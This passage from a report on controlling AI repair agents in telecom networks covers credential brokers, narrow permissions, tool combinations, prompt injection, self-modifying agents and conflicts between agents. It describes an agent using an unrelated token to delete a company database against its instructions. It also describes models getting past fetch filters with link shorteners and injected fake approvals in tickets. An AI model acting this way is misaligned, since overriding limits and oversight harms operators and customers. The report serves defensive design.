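2. The broker checks the agent's certificate and token, and compares the request with the permission for that ticket.
3. It fetches the router's key from secure storage and opens the connection.
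4. It sends the change, then removes any secrets from the router's reply before passing the reply to the model.
5. It closes the connection when the work is done or the permission runs out.

The key never enters the model's context, so the model cannot copy it into a log, save it for another task or reveal it to an attacker. But anyone who takes control of the model can still request any change the permission allows, so the permission has to be narrow too. The broker is also an attractive target because it can reach the keys to many routers, and if it fails, the agents that use it cannot make changes.

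### A sample permission for the forty sites

A permission for this repair might cover one router, one setting, fifteen minutes and one ticket:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Transport repair agent, identified by its certificate |
| Acting for | The transport engineer on duty, who approved the repair |
| Ticket | "Radio outage, forty sites" |
| Device | The router that all forty sites depend on |
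| Setting | The list of permitted VLAN labels on the affected port |
| Allowed | Read the list; add label 110; remove label 110 if the repair fails |
| Refused | Changes to labels 120 and 130, restarts, loading files, and changes to accounts or access rules |
| Valid | 02:20 to 02:35, or until the ticket closes if that is sooner |
| Route | Through the broker only |

This permission would prevent one of the worst mistakes the agent could make, replacing the whole list with 110 alone. The broker would reject that command because it removes labels 120 and 130.

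The fifteen-minute permission must also leave time for the agent to confirm the change before the router's ten-minute timer reverses it. Suppose the agent applies the change at 02:29 and finishes its eight-minute check at 02:37. The repair has worked, but the agent can't confirm the change because its permission ran out at 02:35. At 02:39 the router reverses the repair and the forty sites fail again. To avoid this, the broker should refuse to start the change after 02:25.

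Expiry must also apply to connections that are already open. Some systems check a credential only at login, so an agent that logged in at 02:34 might still be able to make changes at 03:00. The broker therefore has to close the connection when the credential expires. If a problem appears after 02:35, an engineer or a separate rollback program needs separate permission to remove label 110.

The agent needs much wider read access. To find this fault, it had to compare alarms, the map of connections, software records and router settings. It may need access to these for an hour or more, so a longer read permission is reasonable. That permission should exclude stored passwords and keys, because an agent that can read a credential may be able to use it.

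### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its database this way in April 2026. Its agent, running in the coding tool Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had been given a routine task that did not involve deleting anything. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that the deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage. PocketOS's customers temporarily lost access to bookings and customer records. The company recovered its data two days later.

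According to the founder, Jer Crane, the agent ran into a problem with its credentials and found a usable token in a file unrelated to its task. The token was meant for managing web addresses, but the hosting company's system also accepted it for deleting stored data. The agent had instructions not to take destructive or irreversible actions without permission. When asked to explain, it wrote that it had deleted the data to "fix" the credential mismatch and should have asked first. A model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't reliable evidence of why it acted, but this one is consistent with Crane's account.

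A fifteen-minute limit would have saved the database only if the token had expired before the agent found it, because the deletion took just nine seconds. A token that worked only for web addresses would have prevented the deletion regardless of its age.

Expiry is still worth having. An agent that makes ten repairs a day with fifteen-minute permissions can change the network for at most two and a half hours a day, about 10% of the time. If a thief finds one of its old tokens in a log, the token will usually have expired. But a command that shuts down a router's port can take effect in less than nine seconds, so when an agent misuses a permission it has just received, only the scope of that permission limits the damage.

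### Why the agent cannot be its own gatekeeper

The PocketOS agent worked around an obstacle. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes similar behaviour on real websites and servers. In most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Examples in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) include querying a state agency's database without paying the required fee and exploiting a flaw in a university's server.

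In one group of cases, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. The tool presumably checked the address Claude supplied, and a shortened link hid the destination. An operator's filter on an agent's network commands could fail in the same way. If the filter blocks direct access to a router, the agent might log in to a neighbouring router and connect from there.

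Anthropic says that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the security incidents it had reported earlier in the year. The report shows that capable models sometimes do this. Rijo notes that the company did not publish the number of incidents or the share of test runs in which they occurred, so an operator can't use the report to estimate how often a repair agent would do the same. The behaviour does not seem to be limited to Claude, or at least not to Anthropic's tests. Pearce mentions a separate incident in which an AI system accessed an Australian government portal after the portal had denied its first request.

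In response, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. The tools blocked every case in the report, but future workarounds may differ from those cases.

Operators can apply the same principle by controlling how the agent reaches the network. The agent's machine should reach the routers only through the broker. Each router should reject any command from the agent's account that falls outside the rules for that account, and should not let the account log in to other equipment. Instructions in the prompt may still reduce the number of attempts to exceed these limits, but the network should be safe even if the model doesn't follow them.

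When the broker refuses a request, it can also return the reason and let the agent request wider access or hand the case to an engineer, so that the agent has a legitimate next step. A single refused request may be a mistake, but if the agent then tries several other ways to reach the same router, the broker should suspend the agent's access rights and alert someone.

Operators also need records that the agent cannot edit. Pearce asks how much autonomy an operator can safely give an agent without proof of what the agent did and whether it stayed within its limits. The broker's log can show what the agent requested and under which ticket, and the router's log can show what changed. If the router's log contains a change that is missing from the broker's log, an engineer knows that the change reached the router without going through the broker.

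### When narrow rights slow a repair

The main objection to narrow rights is that they can prolong an outage. Suppose the technician had made the same mistake on a backup router too. An agent with permission for one router would repair it, find that some sites were still down, and have to wait for a second permission, whereas an engineer with broad access would fix both without waiting.

The delay prolongs some outages, but the added downtime may be small compared with the damage that narrow rights prevent. Suppose one repair in ten needs a wider permission than expected, and getting it takes 20 minutes while 40 sites are down. That adds 800 site-minutes of outage each time, or 80 per repair on average. Suppose also that a serious mistake with broad rights would disconnect 1,000 sites for an hour, which is 60,000 site-minutes. Narrow rights are then worth the delay if they prevent at least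 one such mistake in every 750 repairs.

If software can grant simple extensions in two minutes, the average delay falls to 8 site-minutes, and narrow rights are worthwhile even if they prevent only one such mistake in 7,500 repairs. For example, an operator could approve the same VLAN repair on the backup router in advance, if the agent must finish and check the repair on the first router before starting on the second. These figures are invented, so an operator would need to use its own records of delays and mistakes.

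Approving routers one at a time would be too slow if a fault is spreading and nobody knows which ones are involved. For such emergencies, the UK code provides for emergency ("break-glass") accounts, with separate strong credentials for each piece of equipment. Using one must trigger an alert, and the operator must then investigate the circumstances and audit what happened.

Engineers should hold these accounts, and agents should not be able to activate them. Logging and alerts discourage misuse by people, who know they will have to explain themselves later, but don't discourage an agent in the same way or stop a fast mistake. At PocketOS, an alert one second into the deletion would have left someone eight seconds to react.

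An engineer who has opened emergency access can still use the agent's help. She could widen its permission for the incident to all the routers in one region for an hour, but only for changes that the routers can reverse by themselves. The agent would keep its own identity, and its commands would still go through the broker. If the broker had failed, the engineer would use the emergency accounts by hand and the agent could only give advice.

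The operator should also count how often engineers use emergency access. If they need it for one repair in ten, the ordinary permissions are probably too narrow or too slow to obtain, and staff will be tempted to leave the wider access open. The review after each emergency should record which permission was missing, so the operator can add it to the ordinary set if the agent is likely to need it again.

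## What changes when an approved agent gains a tool or rewrites its own instructions?

An operator approves an agent with a particular model, instructions, tools, memory and permissions. If any of these changes, the operator is running an agent it has not assessed, and the earlier test results may no longer apply. A new tool can combine with existing ones to let the agent do things that no single tool allows. An agent that learns from its own work can become much better at diagnosis, but in several experiments such agents also became more willing to do harmful things. Operators can keep much of the benefit if the agent only proposes changes to itself and people or separate software decide which to adopt.

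### How two harmless tools combine

Suppose an agent has a tool that restarts a router only if it is carrying no traffic. The operator considers this safe, because restarting an idle router disconnects nobody. Months later, the operator adds a tool that moves a router's traffic to a backup router. This also looks safe, because customers stay connected and the agent can move the traffic back within seconds.

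With both tools, the agent can restart any router that has a backup. It moves the traffic to the backup, and the restart tool's safety check then passes because the router is idle. Before the agent could move traffic, it couldn't make a router idle to pass this check. During the ten-minute restart, every site behind the two routers depends on the backup alone, and the agent can't move the traffic back. If the backup fails, all the sites lose service.

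Tools can also combine to leak information. An agent that can read router settings and comment on an equipment supplier's support tickets can copy a password from a router into a ticket that outsiders read. Neither tool could leak the password alone, because the first sends nothing outside the company and the second has no access to the network.

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) cites a search for vulnerabilities in 20 open-source agent applications with a total of 998 tools. Of the 365 confirmed vulnerabilities, 302 appeared only when an agent used several tools. Reviewers who examined each tool separately would probably have missed most of them.

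Models differ widely in how often they combine tools in harmful ways. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents 150 cases built from pairs of skills, which are packaged procedures that an agent can call. One skill finds a target, such as a device, and the other acts on it. Some of the cases involve network configuration. The skills almost never caused harm alone, but when agents had both, 33.6% of runs ended in harm, although the agents were never told to do anything harmful. The rate was 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4, 48.1% for GPT-5.5 and zero for Claude Opus 4.5. The low figures for single skills are partly a result of the test's design, because the harm it measures usually requires both skills. The differences between models are more informative, since they suggest that a set of tools that is safe with one model may be unsafe with another.

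The number of possible tool combinations grows quickly as an agent gains tools. The tool library in TeleCom-Bench has 23 functions, which an agent can call in 506 ordered pairs. One more function adds 46 pairs. Xie and colleagues give a rough formula for the total risk. If each of N combinations has a probability r of causing harm, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − r)^N. For 46 new pairs and an r of 0.1%, this probability is about 4.5%. The formula assumes that the combinations are independent, which real ones may not be.

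An operator can't test every sequence of tools, but it can start with the riskiest pairs, in which the new tool can change a fact that another tool checks or pass on data that another tool reads.

Software can also enforce limits on combinations of tools while the agent works. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains* proposes combining the rules of every tool the agent has used in a task and allowing only what all of them permit. In the router example, the traffic tool could have a rule that the traffic must always be able to return at once. A restart would break that rule, so the software would block it even though the router was idle. This works only if somebody has written the rule. It may also block useful work, for example by preventing an agent that has read a confidential setting from updating any ticket.

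### Hostile instructions in tickets and logs

A new read tool can't change the network, but it adds a different risk. A language model receives its instructions and the data it has fetched as one stream of text, and can't always tell them apart. An attacker can use this to put instructions in something the agent will read, which is called indirect prompt injection. In the forty-site example, somebody could add a comment to the ticket claiming that the duty manager had approved a full reset of the router. Giving an agent access to customers' tickets exposes it to text that almost anyone can write.

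*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested this risk in network operations by hiding hostile text in tickets, alerts, logs, chat messages and runbooks (written repair procedures). Half of the 80 attacks gave blunt orders, such as to ignore policy, and the other half made plausible claims, such as a fake approval or an emergency runbook update. Three small models each faced every attack and chose one of six simulated tools. Unsafe actions were usually unapproved configuration changes.

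| Protection | Unsafe actions, blunt attacks | Unsafe actions, plausible attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% |
| Warning in the agent's instructions | 13.5% | 37.8% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 8.3% | 28.3% |
| Second check by the same model | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| Block on all configuration changes | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Gate that checks approval records | 0% | 0% |

The gate looks up each proposed change in the operator's change-management system. It allows the change only if the record shows an approval for that tool, that device and that exact edit, and the maintenance window is open. A claim of approval in a ticket has no effect. In the test, the gate let through every legitimate change, whereas the block on all configuration changes stopped all of them.

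The gate scored perfectly largely because the test let attackers write tickets but not alter approval records. The gate also wouldn't stop hostile text from misleading the agent's diagnosis and so persuading an engineer to approve the wrong repair. The models tested have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones would probably resist the attacks better. But even among these small models, Llama 3.1 took an unsafe action in 4% of attacks and Qwen2.5 in 64% when given the same warning. An operator that replaces an agent's model can't assume that the old warnings will still work.

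### Tools that change after approval

Hostile instructions can also come from a tool's description. The model reads the descriptions of all its tools to choose one, so a description can influence the agent even if the agent never calls that tool. For example, a weather tool's description might tell the agent to send the tool the router's settings before every repair. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for managing the risks of agents, uses the term "tool poisoning" for cases where attackers modify, compromise or replace a tool or its interface.

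An honest supplier can also cause trouble by changing a tool after the operator has approved it. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Under this protocol, a program called an MCP server provides the list of tools and runs a tool when the agent calls it. A supplier that operates the server can change a tool's description, or the program behind it, at any time. Suppose the operator approves a tool called "check cell" that only reads a cell's status. The supplier later makes it restart any cell that doesn't respond, because most customers want that. The agent can now interrupt service, although the operator has changed nothing.

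The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets suppliers label their tools. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) lists labels for tools that only read, can destroy something, are safe to repeat, or reach outside their local environment. The MCP specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) calls these labels hints and requires the software that receives them to distrust them by default. The supplier of "check cell" might add a restart function and forget to remove the read-only label. Limiting the tool's network account to read access gives stronger protection, because a restart would then fail.

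An operator can detect some changes by storing a fingerprint (a short code calculated from the text) of the approved tool list and blocking any tool whose description no longer matches. A July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol makes this easier because tool lists no longer vary between connections. If the server follows the standard, an engineer who fetches the list should now see what the agent sees. But the fingerprint would not reveal the new behaviour of "check cell" if the tool's description stayed the same. To prevent such changes, the operator can run its own copy of the server at a fixed version. If the supplier doesn't allow that, the operator can at least retest the tool regularly.

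The protocol leaves these precautions to the companies that use it. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that, according to the specification, MCP itself cannot enforce consent or tool safety. The US National Security Agency's concerns include weak access controls, poor approval workflows and limited audit logging. Its guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), calls for careful implementation, clearer specifications and better validation tools.

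### What agents can discover for themselves

A tool registry lists the tools that agents can use. It gives an operator more control if it records who owns each tool, which version has passed review and which agents may call it. But a registry can also let agents find new tools while they work, without anyone deciding that the agents should have them.

TM Forum's *Enabling multi-vendor, multi-agent autonomous networks* describes a project to build a multi-agent system called Agent Fabric, with operators including Deutsche Telekom, Orange, Telefónica and Vodafone. Each agent registers a profile card that lists its role and the functions it offers. Other agents search registries at runtime to find available agents and tools, and they work together across the network. The planned agents include one that diagnoses incidents, one that manages corrective actions and one that learns from past incidents.

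With this design, an agent can gain power without any change to its own files. For example, an operator might approve a diagnosis agent that can only read, and a supplier might later register a repair agent that accepts requests from other agents. If the diagnosis agent finds the repair agent and asks it to restart a router, the diagnosis agent has in effect gained an execute tool. Agent Fabric's Trusted Advisor component is meant to enforce privacy, policy and trust at runtime, but TM Forum does not explain how it would treat a newly registered agent.

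NGMN asks operators to keep the capability information in registries authenticated, up to date and auditable. But its design also lets an agent choose a partner using its own local knowledge, which could be out of date or wrong. The profile cards don't solve this because a card can document an agent's obligations but can't enforce them, as Bilal and colleagues point out. A safer registry would show each agent only the tools and partners that the operator has approved for it, and hold back new entries until they pass their tests.

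Agents are poor at judging for themselves whether a new tool is safe to add. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. Across 371 samples, the most cautious of six models refused only 7.3% of the time. When told to assess each project's safety first, that model still refused only 69% of the time.

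### What an agent can change about itself

Some self-modifications are much easier for an engineer to check and undo than others. The table ranks five kinds, from easiest to hardest.

| What changes | Example | Inspecting the change | Reversing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent may now edit every router in a region | Easy, because the rules are short and explicit | Restore the old rules. Any network changes made under the new ones remain |
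| Procedures | "Restart the base station before checking its transport link" | Fairly easy, because an engineer can compare the old and new text | Restore the old text |
| Code | A new program that groups alarms | Harder, because it takes a programmer and tests | Restore the old program and repair any data that the new one altered |
| Memory | Thousands of notes about past faults | Hard, because a note's effect depends on when the agent retrieves it and what else it retrieves | Delete the note and everything the agent derived from it |
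| Model weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour | Further training on past incidents | Hardest, because nobody can read a lesson from billions of numbers | Restore the old file, which also removes everything useful the model learned since |

Permissions rank as the easiest to inspect, but the ranking does not measure danger. An agent that can widen its own permissions can remove the limits on everything else it does.

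Memory ranks low because its effects spread. Suppose an agent notes that a restart cleared an alarm, when the fault had cleared by itself. It later turns the note into a repair procedure and shares the procedure with agents in two other regions. Deleting the note leaves all three copies of the procedure in place. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey based on 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn that the same text can be harmless in a single conversation, unsafe as a lasting memory and critical as a rule in a workflow. They found plenty of work on keeping bad entries out of memory, but little evidence on how to repair what an agent has built from one.

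### How Auto-RCA improved its own method

The best telecom evidence for self-modification comes from Auto-RCA, a system that rewrites its own program for diagnosing base-station faults. Wu, Yu and colleagues from the equipment maker ZTE and China Mobile published it in *TN-AutoRCA* (July 2025), together with a test called TN-RCA530. The test has 530 fault scenarios built from the equipment maps and alarms of working base stations. In 501 of them, the alarms fit more than one cause.

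Auto-RCA works in rounds:

1. It runs the current diagnosis program on all 530 scenarios and collects the wrong answers.
2. It looks for the most common type of mistake, such as naming causes that aren't real.
3. It gives a language model this analysis and some examples, and the model writes a new version of the program.
4. It cleans up the new code and runs it on all 530 scenarios.
5. It keeps the new version only if the score has improved.

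The F1 score combines precision, the share of named causes that are correct, and recall, the share of true causes that the program names. The table compares each model's direct answers with the best program it wrote in five rounds.

| Model | F1, direct answers | F1, best program | Recall, direct answers | Recall, best program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.0% | 91.8% | 91.3% | 97.7% |
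| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.0% | 84.5% | 95.4% | 92.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.8% | 79.2% | 96.3% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.5% | 66.3% | 97.4% | 66.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.8% | 61.4% | 95.9% | 98.2% |

Gemini's large gain, almost 33 points, came in the first round. The result is an ordinary program, which is easier to supervise than a learning agent's memory because engineers can read it, compare it with the previous version and run it again on the same alarms.

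The gain on new faults could be much smaller. Auto-RCA learned from its mistakes on the same 530 scenarios used for its final score, so its program may partly fit their quirks. Wu and colleagues used expert rules to work out which alarms each cause would trigger, and a program that reproduced those rules would score well without necessarily diagnosing other faults correctly. A fairer test would let the system learn from, say, 400 scenarios and score it on the other 130.

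The results also show why a single score is a poor basis for accepting a change. Qwen3-235B's program had a higher F1 than its direct answers, but it missed a third of the true causes, while the direct answers missed fewer than 3%. An engineer investigating a fault might prefer the direct answers because they nearly always include the true cause. Precision matters more for an agent that acts on every cause it names. The operator should set minimums for both precision and recall, so that a change can't improve one by letting the other fall too low.

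Suppliers want to bring this kind of learning into daily operations. NVIDIA's *How Telcos Build Autonomous Networks with Agentic AI* describes agents that research an unfamiliar fault and store the successful plan as a skill that other agents can reuse to handle the same fault routinely. NVIDIA, which sells software for this purpose, recommends that engineers review proposals before agents change higher-risk parts of the network.

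### How learning agents became less safe

Auto-RCA's developers measured only whether diagnosis improved. *Your Agent May Misevolve* looked for side effects and found them in all four kinds of change it examined: weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which a system's steps run).

In the memory experiment, a coding agent worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and saved the strategies it learned. Before this, it refused almost every request to write harmful code. With the saved strategies in its prompt, it refused little more than half, although its weights had not changed. In the workflow experiment, software spent 20 rounds searching for a better way to organise coding tasks. The winning workflow wrote three answers and combined them. This looked harmless, but the combining step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request could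 be the most dangerous.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the memory experiment with web and household tasks. The agents saved experience only from harmless tasks, but all seven models then carried out harmful requests more often. The table gives results from both studies.

| What the agent learned from | Measure | Before | After |
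|---|---|---|---|
| Software problems, saved to memory (Qwen3-Coder-480B) | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Coding tasks, used to change the workflow (Qwen2.5-72B) | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Web tasks, saved to memory (GPT-4o) | Harmful requests carried out | 37% | 50% |
| Web tasks, saved to memory (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Harmful requests carried out | 17% | 23% |

To check whether longer prompts alone could explain the change, Zhao and colleagues replaced the saved experience with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate fell back to 38%, close to where it started, so the content of the memories was responsible. Their explanation is that records of completed tasks teach an agent how to act but contain little about when to stop. Retrieving more of these records made the agents less safe, and the effect did not fade as they continued to learn.

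Network agents will receive few requests to write malicious code, so these percentages don't predict how often one would harm a network. The mechanism could still matter, because a memory full of successful repairs might make an agent less likely to conclude that nothing is wrong, or to hand a case to an engineer, when it should.

In another experiment, closer to an operations centre, Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and let it remember the ratings it received. It behaved safely until about round 60. Shortly before that, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund. It then began to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings. A network agent rewarded for closing tickets quickly could similarly learn that restarts clear alarms, even when the fault soon returns. An operator that tested such an agent every few months could miss a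 change this sudden for most of the interval between tests.

Agents also wrote unsafe tools for themselves. In each of 25 cases, an agent could create a tool for a harmless task and was then given a similar task with a hidden security risk. Eight models behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5% of cases, either because the tool was flawed or because the agent used it without the necessary checks. In a network, a script that is safe on one supplier's routers could be unsafe on another's.

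The remedies researchers tried helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Extra safety training after a model had retrained itself raised its safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, also below its starting level. Zhao and colleagues found that memories of refusals reduced harmful actions but also led agents to refuse harmless requests. A network agent with the same problem would escalate faults it could safely fix.

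### Controls that still allow learning

Operators can let an agent record lessons and draft new procedures while it works, but require it to keep using the approved procedures until a review is complete. This delays improvements, perhaps by days, but a bad lesson can't affect the network before the review.

The operator first needs a fixed version of the whole agent. It should record and keep a copy of the exact model, instructions, tool list, procedures, code and memory that the operator assessed. If a supplier hosts the model, the operator should ask for a version that doesn't change without notice. Otherwise, the supplier could change the model but keep the same name.

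Digital signatures can stop an agent from using unapproved procedures. Suppose an agent drafts a new procedure for missing VLAN labels. After the draft passes its tests and an engineer approves it, a release system adds a signature calculated from the text with a secret key. The software that runs the agent loads only procedures with a valid signature, and changing one word of the text makes the signature invalid. The signature proves who approved the procedure and that it hasn't changed since, but the procedure could still be wrong.

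The agent must not have access to the signing key, and it should not be able to change its own permissions or tests. An agent that can edit its tests can raise its score without meaning to, by removing hard cases that it mistakes for errors. Auto-RCA's design is sound in this respect because a separate part of the system runs the tests and decides which version to keep. An agent may still suggest a correction to a test or ask for a wider permission, but somebody else should make the change.

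Memory needs different treatment, because engineers can't review every note. An operator could let the agent store facts immediately, such as which crew repaired a site, but hold back general lessons about what to do. Each note should include its source and date, and each procedure should list the notes it is based on. If a note turns out to be false, engineers can find the procedures based on it.

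### When to assess the agent again

NGMN warns that an agent that once passed a certification "may, after learning and self-adaptation, not pass it anymore". It lists self-learning in live networks among the questions the industry hasn't agreed on, because such learning makes agents harder to verify and control. The industry also hasn't settled how to certify agents in the first place.

Repeating every test after every small edit would be expensive and would discourage useful corrections. The reassessment can instead depend on what the change could affect:

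| Change | What to reassess |
|---|---|
| New wording in a tool's description | Check for hostile instructions, and repeat the tests that involve the tool |
| New read tool | Check who can write the text it returns, and where the agent could send that text |
| New or revised procedure | Test the faults it covers, similar faults that it doesn't cover, and healthy networks |
| New execute tool | Test it in combination with existing tools. The agent only proposes repairs with it until it passes |
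| Wider permissions | Treat the change as a new grant of authority that a person must approve |
| New model or retrained weights | Repeat the full assessment |

Bilal and colleagues propose defining an agent's level of authority by the tools it may use and the gates it must pass. Under this scheme, an agent that gains its first execute tool moves to a higher level and must pass that level's gates as well as a test of the tool itself.

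Small changes can add up. Suppose each new procedure lowers an agent's success rate by half a percentage point, and the operator's tests detect only drops of two points or more. If engineers compare each version with the one before, ten changes can pass and leave the agent five points worse. If they compare each version with the last fully assessed one, they will notice the decline by the fourth change.

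Some urgent security fixes can't wait for a reassessment. The operator can install the fix at once and withdraw the agent's execute tools until the tests are complete. Engineers then have to approve and apply repairs for a few days, but the agent can still diagnose faults.

### How the EU AI Act would treat these changes

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses a similar problem by requiring a new conformity assessment when a high-risk AI system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change made after the system enters the market or service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed.

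A remediation agent may or may not be high-risk under the Act. The high-risk list includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. The recitals describe safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity or people's health, safety and property. An agent meant to prevent equipment from overheating is more likely to fit that description than one that retunes antennas for faster downloads, which probably falls outside it.

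If a provider assessed a high-risk agent only for giving advice, adding an execute tool would probably be a substantial modification because it changes the agent's purpose. Adding a read tool that the provider had already planned for and tested probably would not be.

Self-modification is harder to classify. For systems that keep learning in service, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its technical documentation. A provider could plausibly rely on this exemption if it had specified that the agent may adjust alarm-grouping thresholds within stated limits. A general statement that the agent "learns from experience" would be much weaker grounds, because an assessor couldn't tell from it which changes to expect.

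The rule also gives an operator the legal duties of a provider, including the conformity assessment, if it substantially modifies a supplier's high-risk system. Before connecting its own execute tools to a purchased agent, or letting the agent write new repair procedures, an operator should therefore agree with the supplier on which changes the original assessment covers.

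## What goes wrong when one agent can act across several parts of the network?

An agent that can change several domains can repair faults that a single-domain agent would misread, but one wrong decision can disconnect far more customers. Its changes can also conflict with those of other agents and controllers, even when each works as designed. Most of the benefit comes from being able to read across the whole network, so operators can allow that and still restrict what the agent changes.

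### The case for wide scope

In the forty-site example, an agent that sees only radio data would probably blame a software update, because it can't see the faulty list on the transport router. In the *Agentic NOC* project, T-Mobile USA leads the work on telling radio faults from transport faults. According to TM Forum, the project reports that average repair time fell by up to 60% and that engineers received about 40% fewer incidents. These are early results from the project's own team, and the 60% may be the most favourable case.

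*Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* goes further and argues that language models should direct the radio network's specialised controllers. Each controller is now set up for its own goal, so one may cut capacity to save energy while another acts to raise speeds. A central model could settle such trade-offs by adjusting each controller's goals and limits to fit the operator's priorities. The argument is plausible but untested, since the paper's only experiment measures how much text a model has to process when it checks network logs.

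NGMN agrees that radio control programs often optimise a single measure without accounting for other domains. But it wants agents to use existing controllers as tools, and these have a limited scope that engineers have already tested. An agent could therefore use information from several domains without direct access to every setting.

### What a wider scope costs

The damage an agent can do depends on how fast it can spread a mistake as well as on where it may act. Suppose each router serves 100 sites and an agent applies the same wrong change to one router a minute. If engineers take ten minutes to notice, the agent can disconnect 1,000 sites. An agent limited to one router would disconnect 100 with the same wrong diagnosis.

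A repair can also help one domain and harm another. In the forty-site example, an agent might extend the coverage of neighbouring cells. Suppose those cells share a link that can carry 10 gigabits per second and already carries 7. Taking over another 5 gigabits per second from the failed sites would raise demand on the link to 12. An agent that checked only radio measurements would see an improvement and record a success, even though service would now be slow for everyone on that link, including customers the original fault never affected.

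An agent with access to transport data could check the link first, but only if the operator's records show that the neighbouring sites share it. The more domains an agent can change, the more of these dependencies the records must include.

### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

Much of the research on conflicts between controllers concerns O-RAN, a radio network design whose open interfaces let operators combine equipment and control programs from different suppliers. Programs that act within 10 milliseconds to a second are called xApps, and those that take longer are called rApps. Some use AI and others follow simple rules, but their conflicts arise in the same way. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reviews 106 papers on the problem and uses O-RAN's three types of conflict.

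| Conflict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Two programs set the same parameter to different values. | One program lowers the offset that decides when phones switch cells, to relieve a crowded cell. Another raises it, to stop phones switching too early. |
| Indirect | Two programs change different parameters that are known to affect the same result. | One program tilts an antenna and another changes the switching offset. Both changes move the boundary between cells. |
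| Implicit | One program's change harms another's results through a link that nobody had recorded. | One program switches off a block of frequencies to save energy. Another, responsible for speeds, sees them fall without knowing why. |

In a direct conflict, the latest command replaces the earlier one, and the program that sent the earlier command is not notified. That program may detect only that its change had no effect, and try again.

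The line between indirect and implicit conflicts is less clear, as *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) points out. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025) gives an example of an implicit conflict in which one program changes a cell's bandwidth and so changes how much capacity another has available to divide. An engineer who knows how the two are related might call this conflict indirect. Under Wadud and colleagues' definition, an implicit conflict becomes an indirect one once somebody records the link. Reviews of past incidents are therefore useful because each can add a link for software to check.

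When two programs control the same setting, the one that acts more often may determine its value. Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, explain that programs acting equally often can make a setting swing back and forth, but a program that acts every 0.1 seconds will prevail over one that acts every 5 seconds. They predict the combined result by weighting each program by how often it acts. For example, an energy-saving program that acts every 2 seconds gets a weight of 83%, against 17% for a speed-raising program that acts every 10 seconds. In a test with three users, the predicted download speeds closely matched the measured ones. The method assumes that neither program changes its behaviour in response to the other, which may not hold for agents that adapt.

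A remediation agent would usually be slower than a network controller. One language-model system in Wadud and colleagues' survey took about 9 seconds to turn a request into a network policy, while the controller processed a command in under a millisecond. A fast controller could undo an agent's correct change almost immediately.

### How two correct repairs can make traffic swing

Suppose two links, A and B, can each carry 10 gigabits per second. Link A has 12 to carry and link B has 4. A radio agent finds slow cells on link A and moves phones to neighbouring cells on link B. A transport agent finds that link A is full and reroutes some of its traffic over link B. Each agent correctly calculates that moving 4 gigabits would leave 8 on each link. Both receive new traffic figures every five minutes.

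| Time | Link A | Link B | What each agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 12 | 4 | Moves 4 from A to B |
| 18:05 | 4 | 12 | Moves 4 from B to A |
| 18:10 | 12 | 4 | Moves 4 from A to B |

Together, the two agents leave one link overloaded all evening, although either one alone would have solved the problem in one step. Each agent's log contains only sensible responses to accurate readings, so an engineer who reads only one log will find no mistake.

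The traffic stops swinging if one agent acts first and the other waits for new figures. Slowing both agents equally would not help, because they would still move traffic at the same time.

### What tests of conflict resolution found

Agents with opposing goals can cause similar swings. In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) tested two rule-based agents on real 5G software with a simulated radio link. The cell had 51 blocks of radio capacity to divide between two groups of customers. One agent gave the first group more blocks when its delay was too long. The other saved energy by cutting the total number of blocks when some went unused. The first agent's increases created spare capacity, which led the second to make cuts that could lengthen the delay again.

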